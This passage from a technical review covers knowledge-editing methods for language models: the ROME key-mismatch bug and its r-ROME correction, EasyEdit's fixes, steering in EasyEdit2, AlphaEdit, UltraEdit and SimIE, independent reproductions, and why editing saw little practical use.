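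W′ = W + (v* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk°)

The averaged key appears in both the numerator and the denominator, as part of C⁻¹k̄. The unprefixed key appears in the current output, Wk°, and as the last factor of the denominator.

If the update uses the same key throughout, the denominator is that key's squared length after whitening, which is always positive. If it uses two different keys, the denominator is the dot product of the two whitened keys. This is close to zero when they are nearly at right angles, and dividing by it makes the update very large.

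In the two-dimensional example, W is again the identity matrix, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the edit should make k̄ = (1, 1) return (2, 1). Then C⁻¹k̄ is (0.25, 1), and the correct denominator is 1.25. Now suppose the unprefixed key is (1, −0.2).

- The denominator becomes 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, a 25th of what it should be.
- The gap to close, v* − Wk°, is (1, 1.2). Dividing it by 0.05 gives (20, 24).
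- Multiplying this column by the row (0.25, 1) and adding the result to W gives a matrix with rows (6, 20) and (6, 25).

The new matrix returns exactly (2, 1) for the unprefixed key, so the edit worked by that standard. But the common key (1, 0), which returned (1.2, 0) after the correct edit, now returns (6, 6), and the rare key (0, 1) returns (20, 25). If the unprefixed key had been (1.1, 0.9), the denominator would have been 1.175 and the mistake would have made little difference. The same is true for most facts, which is probably why the fault went unnoticed for so long.

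Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured the fraction's numerator and denominator in real models. For each model, they compared the CounterFact edits that had caused collapse with 1,000 other CounterFact edits chosen at random. The last column is the average numerator divided by the average denominator.

| Model | Edits | Numerator (size) | Denominator | Quotient |
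|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Collapse | 168.55 | 0.04 | about 4,200 |
| GPT-2 XL | Normal | 79.91 | 9.60 | 8.3 |
| GPT-J | Collapse | 140.27 | 0.04 | about 3,500 |
| GPT-J | Normal | 88.69 | 12.78 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Collapse | 4.57 | 0.01 | about 460 |
| Llama-2-7B | Normal | 16.52 | 2.63 | 6.3 |

The large ratios are approximate because the published denominators have only two decimals. Still, a 500-fold difference in the GPT models is close to the 400-fold difference in weight changes found in the earlier study of disabling edits.

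### Why only some facts trigger it

Nearly all the edits that collapsed GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a single-token subject at the start of the prompt. The few exceptions on GPT-J were names like "Jackson Jackson". When a single-token subject starts the prompt, the unprefixed key comes from the first token of the text, while the averaged key comes from the same word at later positions.

The first token in a prompt can attend only to itself. Yang and colleagues found that, in the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits, the keys of different first tokens lay close together, at an average distance of 0.6 from their centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. When they added random text before the dangerous prompts, the keys looked normal.

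Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral avoid this problem because their tokenizers put a special marker before every text, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, the edits that had broken the GPT models broke these models too. The reason first tokens behave this way is less clear. Giving the first token the second token's position signal reduced the damage in GPT-2 XL but not in GPT-J, so position alone does not explain it.

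The 21 edits that collapsed Llama 2 are harder to explain. Their subjects end in a full stop, and their denominators are also tiny, but nobody has shown why the two keys diverge. The same edits did not harm four other models, including Llama 3.

The first token's importance also explains why Yang and colleagues' earlier experiments with zsRE facts never collapsed GPT-J. The prompts in zsRE are questions that begin with words like "What" or "Which", so the subject rarely comes first.

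The two papers agree on the fault, and Yang and colleagues credit Gupta's team with finding it at the same time. Gupta and colleagues call disabling edits an artefact of the implementation. This is correct but incomplete, because the fault does serious harm only when the key is unusual. Yang and colleagues explain where most of those keys come from. In another version of their abstract, Gupta and colleagues also promise a detailed mathematical explanation.

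### What the correction changed

The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. Yang and colleagues made the same change and called it C-ROME. The table gives the highest perplexity they measured after any single edit in each group.

| Code and edits | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 69 | 49 | 33 |
| Original, collapse edits | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
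| Corrected, collapse edits | 71 | 52 | 33 |
| Original, normal edits | 74 | 51 | 37 |
| Corrected, normal edits | 70 | 51 | 34 |

The corrected code prevents the collapses, but most of the edits that used to cause them fail. For those facts, it produced the new answer only 5% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama 2. The same happens in the two-dimensional example, where the key (1, −0.2) returns (1.04, −0.2) after the correct edit, almost exactly what it returned before, because the edit was made for a different key.

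Yang and colleagues address this weakness by putting random text before the question when using the edited model. This raised success to 100% in both GPT models and 91% in Llama 2, although the edit still worked on only 17% to 33% of reworded questions. In a chatbot, instructions or earlier messages usually come before the question, so the weakness may matter less in practice than on a benchmark.

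Gupta and colleagues tested r-ROME on 5,000 CounterFact edits. "Overall" is the same combined score as in the ROME paper.

| Test | Code | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, single edits | Original | 99.9 | 96.4 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, single edits | r-ROME | 99.0 | 95.8 | 76.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, single edits | Original | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
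| GPT-J, single edits | r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 in sequence | Original | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| GPT-J, 5,000 in sequence | r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |

The correction makes little difference for single edits. The gain of nearly three points on GPT-J looks doubtful, because the original code's GPT-J scores are almost the same as its GPT-2 XL scores, and Meng and colleagues had reported 91.5 for GPT-J. That is less than a point below r-ROME's score.

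The gain on sequences of edits is much larger and easier to believe. However, Gupta and colleagues overstate it when they write that r-ROME allows sequential editing at scale without loss of performance. Locality is 59.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also acknowledge in their limitations section that the model still degrades as edits accumulate, which is consistent with the Mirage study's results for the corrected version.

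Another variant, p-ROME, uses the unprefixed key everywhere. It also avoids the collapses, but on GPT-2 XL it reduced generalization to 88.7%. Random prefixes therefore help an edit carry over to rewordings, and the mistake was using them in only part of the formula.

### How the fault reached EasyEdit

EasyEdit almost certainly inherited the fault, because it reuses parts of ROME's code and Yang and colleagues were running ROME through it when they first found that a single edit could make a model collapse. Their later study showed that using one key consistently stopped those same edits from causing collapse.

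In the GitHub issue *Incorporating Corrected Implementation of ROME in EasyEdit*, Akshat Gupta asked EasyEdit's developers to adopt r-ROME. They agreed but were busy with a conference deadline, so they invited him to submit the code. His team did so, and the developers then postponed the work until after 22 May 2024. The request was apparently still open on 27 May. By 12 June, r-ROME had its own row in the README, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, about three months after Gupta and colleagues published the correction.

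The developers added r-ROME alongside ROME instead of replacing it. Keeping the original helps anyone who needs to reproduce old results, but a newcomer who wants ROME will naturally choose the method with that name. The copy of the news log at Ecosyste.ms, which runs to March 2025, lists tutorials and accepted papers but has no entry for r-ROME, so newcomers wouldn't learn about it there. The code in a user's duplicate of the online demo by Wang and colleagues loads ROME, GRACE and WISE, but not r-ROME.

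Later researchers have tended to treat the correction, R-ROME, as a separate method. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, 2025), for example, tests it alongside ROME. FastEdit's developer last changed the code seven months before the correction appeared, so if FastEdit has the same fault, nobody has fixed it there.

### EasyEdit's corrections of November 2024

EasyEdit also had faults that its developers don't attribute to the original release. On 9 November 2024 they fixed a bug in the KnowEdit results (issue 390) with help from the GitHub user StarLooo. Ten days later, Zhang, Yao and colleagues announced revised results for Table 4, the main table of their survey, on the benchmark's project page, *KnowEdit*. They had fixed computational bugs in EasyEdit's ROME and MEMIT code (issue 427) and improved AdaLoRA, a fine-tuning method.

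The developers' claim that the new results are better is only partly true. Edit success rose, but locality fell on WikiData recent and WikiData counterfact. In the revised table, as reproduced on GitLink, ROME's locality is below 55% on both datasets.

The fixes came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed. The zsRE part of the benchmark also grew, from 1,230 test questions in the June 2024 README to 1,301 in the later copy at Ecosyste.ms, so old and new zsRE scores may not cover the same questions.

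Better settings can change a comparison as much as a bug can, and AdaLoRA is an example. In the revised table, it beats ROME on edit success, portability and locality in all three fact datasets. These results add to the evidence from FT-M in favor of ordinary training.

Not every results table changed after the corrections. The 2026 copy of the README on GitLink still shows the older zsRE comparison on Llama 2, with the same scores for ROME and MEMIT as in the EasyEdit paper. Either the bugs didn't affect those scores or nobody reran the test.

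### Which comparisons to doubt

The key fault hardly affects averages over single edits. ROME's high score in the original paper still holds, since r-ROME scores about as high on GPT-2 XL.

The bug in ROME's code matters more for long sequences of CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL or GPT-J. The MEMIT paper compared ROME with MEMIT on 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J. At a rate of one in 260, about 38 of those edits would be dangerous, and one is enough to break the model. ROME's corrected score of 80.2 after 5,000 edits isn't directly comparable with MEMIT's 85.8 after 10,000, but it suggests that much of MEMIT's lead came from the bug. ROME also failed in the paper's zsRE comparison, which the bug probably affected less because few zsRE prompts begin with the subject.

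Studies that ran ROME or MEMIT through EasyEdit before 19 November 2024 may also contain errors from the bugs in issue 427. The code-editing benchmark CLMEEval is a likely example, since EasyEdit's developers announced its acceptance at a conference eight days before they announced the fix. The experiment in which both methods had a locality of zero on CodeLlama is worth rerunning, although the bugs may not have affected that result.

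Some faults made ROME look better than it was, such as the weak fine-tuning baseline FT-L, which also came from the ROME repository. In January 2024 the developers corrected their evaluation of MEND, another competitor, and said this affected its performance slightly.

A reader often can't tell which of these faults a given study contains. Because EasyEdit lacked tagged releases, a paper that only names the toolkit doesn't identify which version of the code produced its results. Several studies may also agree because they share a bug, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

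Separate copies of the code would probably have been worse, though. Outsiders proposed r-ROME and FT-M and helped with the KnowEdit fix, and they had one obvious place to report problems. Anyone who then downloaded EasyEdit again got the new code without having to know about the problem. The exception is r-ROME, which users have to select by name. It would have been safer to call the corrected code ROME and keep the old version under another name.

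## The record after the negative results: what developers and users changed

EasyEdit's developers acted on several of the criticisms, some very quickly, but they usually added something new and left the old version in place. The table lists four findings alongside later changes in EasyEdit's README and change log.

| Finding | Published | Change in EasyEdit | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning an edit spoils answers about similar subjects | 2023 | A "distracting" locality test | by mid-2024 |
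| ROME's released code mixes two keys | March 2024 | r-ROME, listed beside ROME | by June 2024 |
| Long series of edits break the model | 2024 | AlphaEdit, a method for long series | October 2024 |
| Teacher forcing inflates scores | February 2025 | The Mirage test, beside the older one | 4 March 2025 |

The Mirage test is the clearest case of a study changing the toolkit. In the log, the developers name the paper, write that its test "better aligns with real-world requirements" and thank the GitHub user WanliYoung, presumably Wanli Yang, who led the study. So a critic seems to have supplied the code only weeks after publishing the criticism. In EasyEdit's 2024 README, the developers also cite *Detecting Edit Failures* as the source of the "distracting" test.

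The dates alone are weak evidence of what caused these changes. The developers had already switched their Chinese benchmark, CKnowEdit, to scoring by a judge model on 3 January 2025, before the Mirage study appeared, and they gave much the same reason. They might have changed other tests even without the study. They gave no reason in the log for adding AlphaEdit. They added it in the month its paper came out, as they might have done with any promising method.

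They also kept adding editing methods after the Mirage study. Between May and October 2025 they announced six in the log, including NAMET, which changes one line of MEMIT, and AnyEdit, which handles long unstructured texts. The latest is SimIE, announced in October. Later entries cover other work, such as a memory system for AI agents and a benchmark for steering.

On 8 July 2026 EasyEdit's developers announced a major upgrade. The toolkit now works with version 5 of the transformers library and with newer models, edits more reliably across several graphics cards, and has expanded support for vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once. The upgrade matters to engineers because old library versions had been an obstacle for them, but it doesn't show that any of them use the toolkit.

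### EasyEdit2 and steering

On 3 April 2025, a month after adding the Mirage test, the developers introduced EasyEdit2, a toolkit for steering models instead of editing their weights. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EasyEdit2*, call the older toolkit "legacy EasyEdit". One of their main methods, Contrastive Activation Addition, works in three steps:

1. The user supplies pairs of examples, one showing the wanted behaviour and one showing the opposite.
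2. The toolkit runs the model on both and averages the differences between their hidden states at one layer. This average is the steering vector, v.
3. Whenever the model runs, the toolkit adds a multiple of v to the hidden state at that layer, so h becomes h + αv.

The number α sets a vector's strength. Setting it to zero restores the original model exactly, whereas a ROME user would need a copy of the old weights to undo an edit. Users can also combine several vectors or use ready-made ones from a library.

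ROME mainly affects inputs whose keys overlap with the edit's key, but a simple steering vector shifts the hidden state for every prompt while it is on. Such a vector should therefore suit a general trait, such as a cheerful tone, better than a list of 500 unrelated corrections.

Xu and colleagues give two reasons for building EasyEdit2. They say that control over a model's behaviour should leave the underlying model intact and let users adjust the strength, and that existing steering methods were scattered and took expertise to use. *Take Control of What Your LLM Knows and Does* (2025), by EasyEdit's developers, adds that "knowledge editing alone is not enough", because users also want to block harmful output, switch tone or guide a model's reasoning. The wish to leave the model intact fits the evidence that editing can damage models, but neither explanation mentions the critical studies.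 The developers still recommend the older toolkit for fixing outdated facts, so EasyEdit2 looks more like an expansion of their work than a retreat from knowledge editing.

Xu and colleagues' experiments don't show that steering could replace ROME either. They tested safety and sentiment, where Contrastive Activation Addition raised Gemma-2-9B's share of positive replies from 59% to 73%. Their only factual example changes the model's answer about the current US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. In another example, steering a model to reason more briefly had a side effect: it called 9.11 and 9.8 equal, though without steering it had correctly called 9.8 larger. They warn that stronger steering doesn't reliably give better results and note that plain prompts often work well with little setup.

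### What the "Reflection" post concedes

On 15 May 2025 the developers linked a blog post, *Reflection on Knowledge Editing*, by Yunzhi Yao, Canyu Chen and colleagues. Its writers come from both sides of the argument. Yao and Shumin Deng taught the EasyEdit group's tutorial on editing, Chen worked on HalluEditBench, and Jia-Chen Gu led the 2024 study of how editing harms general abilities.

One post, presented as a progress report, calls AlphaEdit the most popular editing method and cites its 91.13% accuracy on reworded questions, but says that "real-world generation for the edited model remains unsatisfactory". As a hypothetical example, an edited model might name a company's new chief executive when asked directly, then go back to the old name when the question comes up inside a story. The post calls for harder benchmarks and more research, and describes editing as still in its infancy.

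The AlphaEdit paper reports 91.13% accuracy on reworded questions for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits from zsRE. The unedited model already scores 36% on the same questions, so editing does not account for all of that accuracy.

### How AlphaEdit protects stored keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that MEMIT's balance between old and new facts favours the new ones, and that the harm to the old ones builds up over a series of edits. They therefore let an edit change W only in directions in which the old keys have almost no component.

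1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀, and compute K₀K₀ᵀ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are directions, and its eigenvalues, which measure how strongly the old keys use each direction.
3. Keep only the directions with eigenvalues of at most 0.01, and put them side by side in a matrix U.
4. Compute P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a key by P removes everything except its part in the kept directions.

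AlphaEdit then adds ΔP to W instead of Δ. Since P removes nearly all of every old key, ΔPK₀ is close to zero, and the edited W returns almost the same values for those keys as before. The directions that P keeps make up an approximate null space of the old keys, because eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in practice.

With the old facts protected, AlphaEdit chooses Δ to minimise three things together:

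‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − M₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third discourages changes to facts from earlier edits, whose keys are in Kₚ. With R = M₁ − WK₁ as in MEMIT, and I for the identity matrix, the solution is:

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

P depends only on the model and the sampled facts, so a user computes it once. Fang and colleagues describe the change to MEMIT as a single line of code.

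In the two-dimensional example, C had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so ordinary keys used both directions and AlphaEdit would have had no room for any edit. If the second value were 0.001 instead of 1, P would keep only the second number of each key. To make (1, 1) return (2, 1), AlphaEdit would then give W′ the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1). The common key (1, 0) would still return exactly (1, 0), but the edited key would return (1.5, 1), only halfway to the target, because AlphaEdit penalizes large changes.

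Suppose a second edit is meant to add (0, 1) to the output for the key (2, 1). After projection, this key is identical to the first, so any change to the second fact changes the first by the same amount. The formula makes a third of the wanted change to both. A real matrix has many more free directions, but still a finite number, so edits must eventually interfere with each other. Projection also doesn't protect other facts about the edited subject, because they share its key.

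The table compares MEMIT and AlphaEdit after 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using the scores that Fang and colleagues report.

| Model | Method | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact locality | zsRE generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 | 31.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 | 91.1 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 63.6 | 90.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 75.5 | 96.0 |

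On Llama 3, MEMIT fails the usual tests, but AlphaEdit passes them. On GPT-J, MEMIT already did well, and AlphaEdit mainly improves locality. Users therefore can't infer much about any particular model from the average improvement of 36.7% that Fang and colleagues report.

### Independent tests of AlphaEdit

Ananth Suresh and Arya Hariharan ran AlphaEdit's released code in 2026 for *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. At 2,000 edits, they got nearly the same reliability, generalization and locality as the original paper. They then continued to 10,000 edits, compared with 3,000 in the original paper. The table gives reliability on CounterFact, where guessing would score about 50%.

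| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Suresh and Hariharan conclude that AlphaEdit's protection stops working at around 5,000 edits, perhaps because it has used up the free directions. But GPT-J's recovery is very odd, because a model that had really lost its first 5,000 edits would be unlikely to regain them after 5,000 more. GPT-J's scores on general tasks also fell only gradually. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an evaluation error. An error seems more likely, and it may have affected the results for all four models at 5,000 edits.

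Llama-3-8B's results on other tasks are the better evidence for a limit. By 10,000 edits, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a text, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also got worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe. A user who needs a few hundred corrections may never come near this limit.

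AlphaEdit's success also varied with the model. It scored 99.8% for reliability on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan tentatively attribute the low Gemma score to an extra normalization step after the model's MLP. Phi-3 scored 48.9%, but that result probably reflects a problem with the test, because the measured probabilities for "Paris" and "Berlin" were about equal even before editing, on a question where one of them was right. A working copy of Phi-3 should favor the right answer.

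More worrying for users, the edited models wrote incoherently even though their probability scores matched those in the paper. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the text-generation code. Replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited models, but the edited ones stayed incoherent, and the researchers could not tell whether the editing or another fault was responsible.

Other independent tests had mixed results. AlphaEdit preserved off-topic answers well in Chen and colleagues' medical study, but it disturbed unrelated predictions more than MEMIT did in Liu and colleagues' batch test. The second result is awkward for a method meant to leave other knowledge unchanged, although a single batch doesn't test how well the method prevents damage over a long series of edits.

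Developers of rival methods report worse failures at 20,000 edits. Xiaojie Gu's team, which developed UltraEdit, measured AlphaEdit's reliability on zsRE at 74.3% on Llama 3, 50.2% on GPT-J and 0% on Mistral. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples of collapsed output and lost edits from several baselines, including AlphaEdit. Rivals have an interest in making baselines look weak, but these results are consistent with Llama 3's decline in the reproduction.

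### UltraEdit and SimIE

UltraEdit drops both causal tracing and the need for a named subject. For each batch of edits, it works as follows:

1. The model processes each question with its new answer. At every layer to be edited, UltraEdit records the hidden state h at the answer's position and the gradient g, which shows how the layer's output should move to make the answer more likely.
2. It joins h and g into one vector, subtracts the average of all such vectors so far, and divides by their standard deviation. Gu's team calls this lifelong normalization, because the average and deviation keep updating as edits accumulate.
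3. It splits the result into h̃ and g̃ again and computes the wanted change in output, v = −η‖h̃‖²g̃, where η is a small constant.
4. It solves for the whole batch at once with Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV. The rows of H are the hidden states, and the rows of V are the wanted changes.

Apart from matrix layout, step 4 is MEMIT's formula with I in place of C₀, the record of ordinary keys. Gu's team justifies this by arguing that normalization makes all directions about equally common. However, that argument depends on H containing normalized hidden states, and UltraEdit uses the original ones, so the theory doesn't quite describe the method. For a single edit, Δ is a multiple of h times the normalized gradient, which is close to one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

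Normalization clearly matters, whatever the explanation. Without it, average reliability on zsRE fell from 84.5% to 36.2%. When the team stopped updating the average and deviation, reliability fell to 1.1%.

According to EasyEdit's log, UltraEdit can make 20,000 edits to a 7-billion-parameter model in five minutes. That is about 0.015 seconds per edit, compared with 2.7 seconds for MEMIT on GPT-J, though the hardware may differ. The table shows the UltraEdit team's results on Llama-3-8B. RLEdit trains a second network to produce the edits. UltraEditBench is the UltraEdit team's own dataset.

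| Dataset and number of edits | Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, none | – | 36.8 | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| zsRE, 20,000 | AlphaEdit | 74.3 | 67.9 | 22.9 |
| zsRE, 20,000 | RLEdit | 91.3 | 89.7 | 41.9 |
| zsRE, 20,000 | UltraEdit | 90.1 | 87.4 | 49.5 |
| UltraEditBench, none | – | 27.3 | 26.4 | 27.2 |
| UltraEditBench, 2 million | UltraEdit | 83.5 | 79.1 | 78.1 |

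Perfectly local edits would leave the locality score unchanged, yet after two million edits it had nearly tripled. The edited model must have learned something that helps with the "unrelated" questions, perhaps the usual form of the answers. That may be welcome, but it means the score can't measure how many of its earlier answers the model kept. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in older locality scores.

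Gu's team offers some better evidence. After 20,000 edits, Llama 3's results on four general benchmarks were almost unchanged, and UltraEdit kept its lead on zsRE when a judge model scored whole answers with the Mirage prompt. The team did not repeat the general benchmarks after two million edits. Llama 3 still had difficulty reasoning with new facts. After 17,000 edits from another dataset, WikiBigEdit, it passed 79.6% of direct tests but only 35.6% of questions that combine two facts, up from 26.4% before editing.

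SimIE is meant to help existing methods that work well for one round of edits but fail over many. Guo, Guo and colleagues presented it at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, in *Towards Lifelong Model Editing via Simulating Ideal Editor*. It uses the Moore-Penrose inverse, a generalised matrix inverse that gives the smallest solution to a set of linear equations. The method makes two mathematical assumptions. Guo and colleagues show that if one fails, the result is still either close to the best solution or stable as edits accumulate. If both fail, users have to trade one property against the other. Guo and colleagues report that SimIE brings standard methods up to the level of specialised ones.

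The scores for UltraEdit and SimIE come from their own developers. AlphaEdit's early scores were equally impressive, but others found weaknesses when they tested it with more edits, other models and other measures.

### Did the negative results reduce adoption?

Research on editing continued after the negative results. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies the normalization behind UltraEdit, and *HiEdit* proposes another method for long series of edits. The failures also gave researchers new problems to work on. Fang and colleagues cite the work on forgetting by Gupta and colleagues when they explain why AlphaEdit is needed, and Gu's team cites the collapses found by Yang and colleagues. EasyEdit gained stars more slowly after mid-2024, but the star counts are too far apart in time to tie the slowdown to any one study.

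Researchers did change which methods they used, and the same citations are good evidence that the negative results contributed. EasyEdit's developers now offer a notebook in the README that changes the US president from Biden to Trump and back. Its listed methods include WISE, AlphaEdit, AdaLoRA and prompts, but not ROME or MEMIT. The two older methods still work with seven of the eight model families in the README's table, while UltraEdit works with four and AlphaEdit with two. Someone with a less common model may therefore have to use ROME.

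The choice of test has changed less. Gu's team used a judge model to score answers only for zsRE, citing the cost, and used cheaper automatic scores everywhere else. Developers may therefore accept the criticism of the old test and still rely on it for most of their results.

Practical use is much harder to assess. No commercial product was documented as using knowledge editing, so a decline in use would not have been visible. The results may have discouraged some people from trying editing, but showing that would require accounts from engineers who considered ROME or MEMIT and rejected them because of the tests.

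### Other reasons for weak practical use

Companies that build on models from OpenAI or Anthropic normally can't access the weights, which would have limited the use of editing even if every edit had worked. This probably rules out a large share of potential users, but it doesn't explain why companies that run Llama or Qwen themselves would avoid editing.

Those companies can use retrieval instead. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for each question and puts the relevant text into the prompt, so they can correct a fact by correcting a document. The technique dates from 2020, two years before ROME. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) compared retrieval with editing at the scale a real update might need. Tom Hartvigsen, who developed GRACE, is a co-author.

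Thede and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiBigEdit, with 506,035 questions drawn from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. Some months brought more than 100,000 changes. Before any update, the language models they tested got an average of 82% of the questions wrong. They found that retrieval could beat the editing methods, even on the measures that editing researchers use. So could repeated fine-tuning combined with model merging, which blends the weights of several versions of a model.

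Thede and colleagues note that retrieval requires more computation for each answer and works poorly on questions that combine several facts. Gu's team adds that retrieved text can conflict with what the model learned in training. These are fair points, but neither study settles whether the newest editors can match retrieval. Gu's team describes only editing methods and fine-tuning as baselines for UltraEdit, and Thede and colleagues tested older editors, such as ROME, MEMIT and WISE.

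If a list of corrections is short enough to fit in the prompt, retrieval may be unnecessary. Putting corrections in the prompt beat ROME in the RippleEdits tests. However, the model has to process the list with every question, and the HalluEditBench results suggest that it would be more likely to change its answer when a user disputes it.

Fine-tuning is the most direct competitor to editing because it also puts new facts into the weights. Training a single layer with FT-M did better than ROME on KnowEdit, and engineers who already fine-tune their models can do this without a new tool. UltraEdit resembles a fine-tuning step, which suggests that editing and fine-tuning may not remain distinct.

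Nearly everyone who gives these reasons is a researcher, including EasyEdit's own developers. An engineer who picks retrieval over ROME has little cause to write about it. The evidence supports only a rough ranking. Closed weights probably prevent the most people from using editing, and most of the rest probably choose retrieval or prompts, since both were available before anyone had tested ROME thoroughly.

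The negative results can't be completely separated from these other reasons, because retrieval and fine-tuning look better when edits fail. Newer methods could help separate them. If outside tests confirm UltraEdit's results and companies that run their own models still don't use it, unreliable edits were probably not what held them back.
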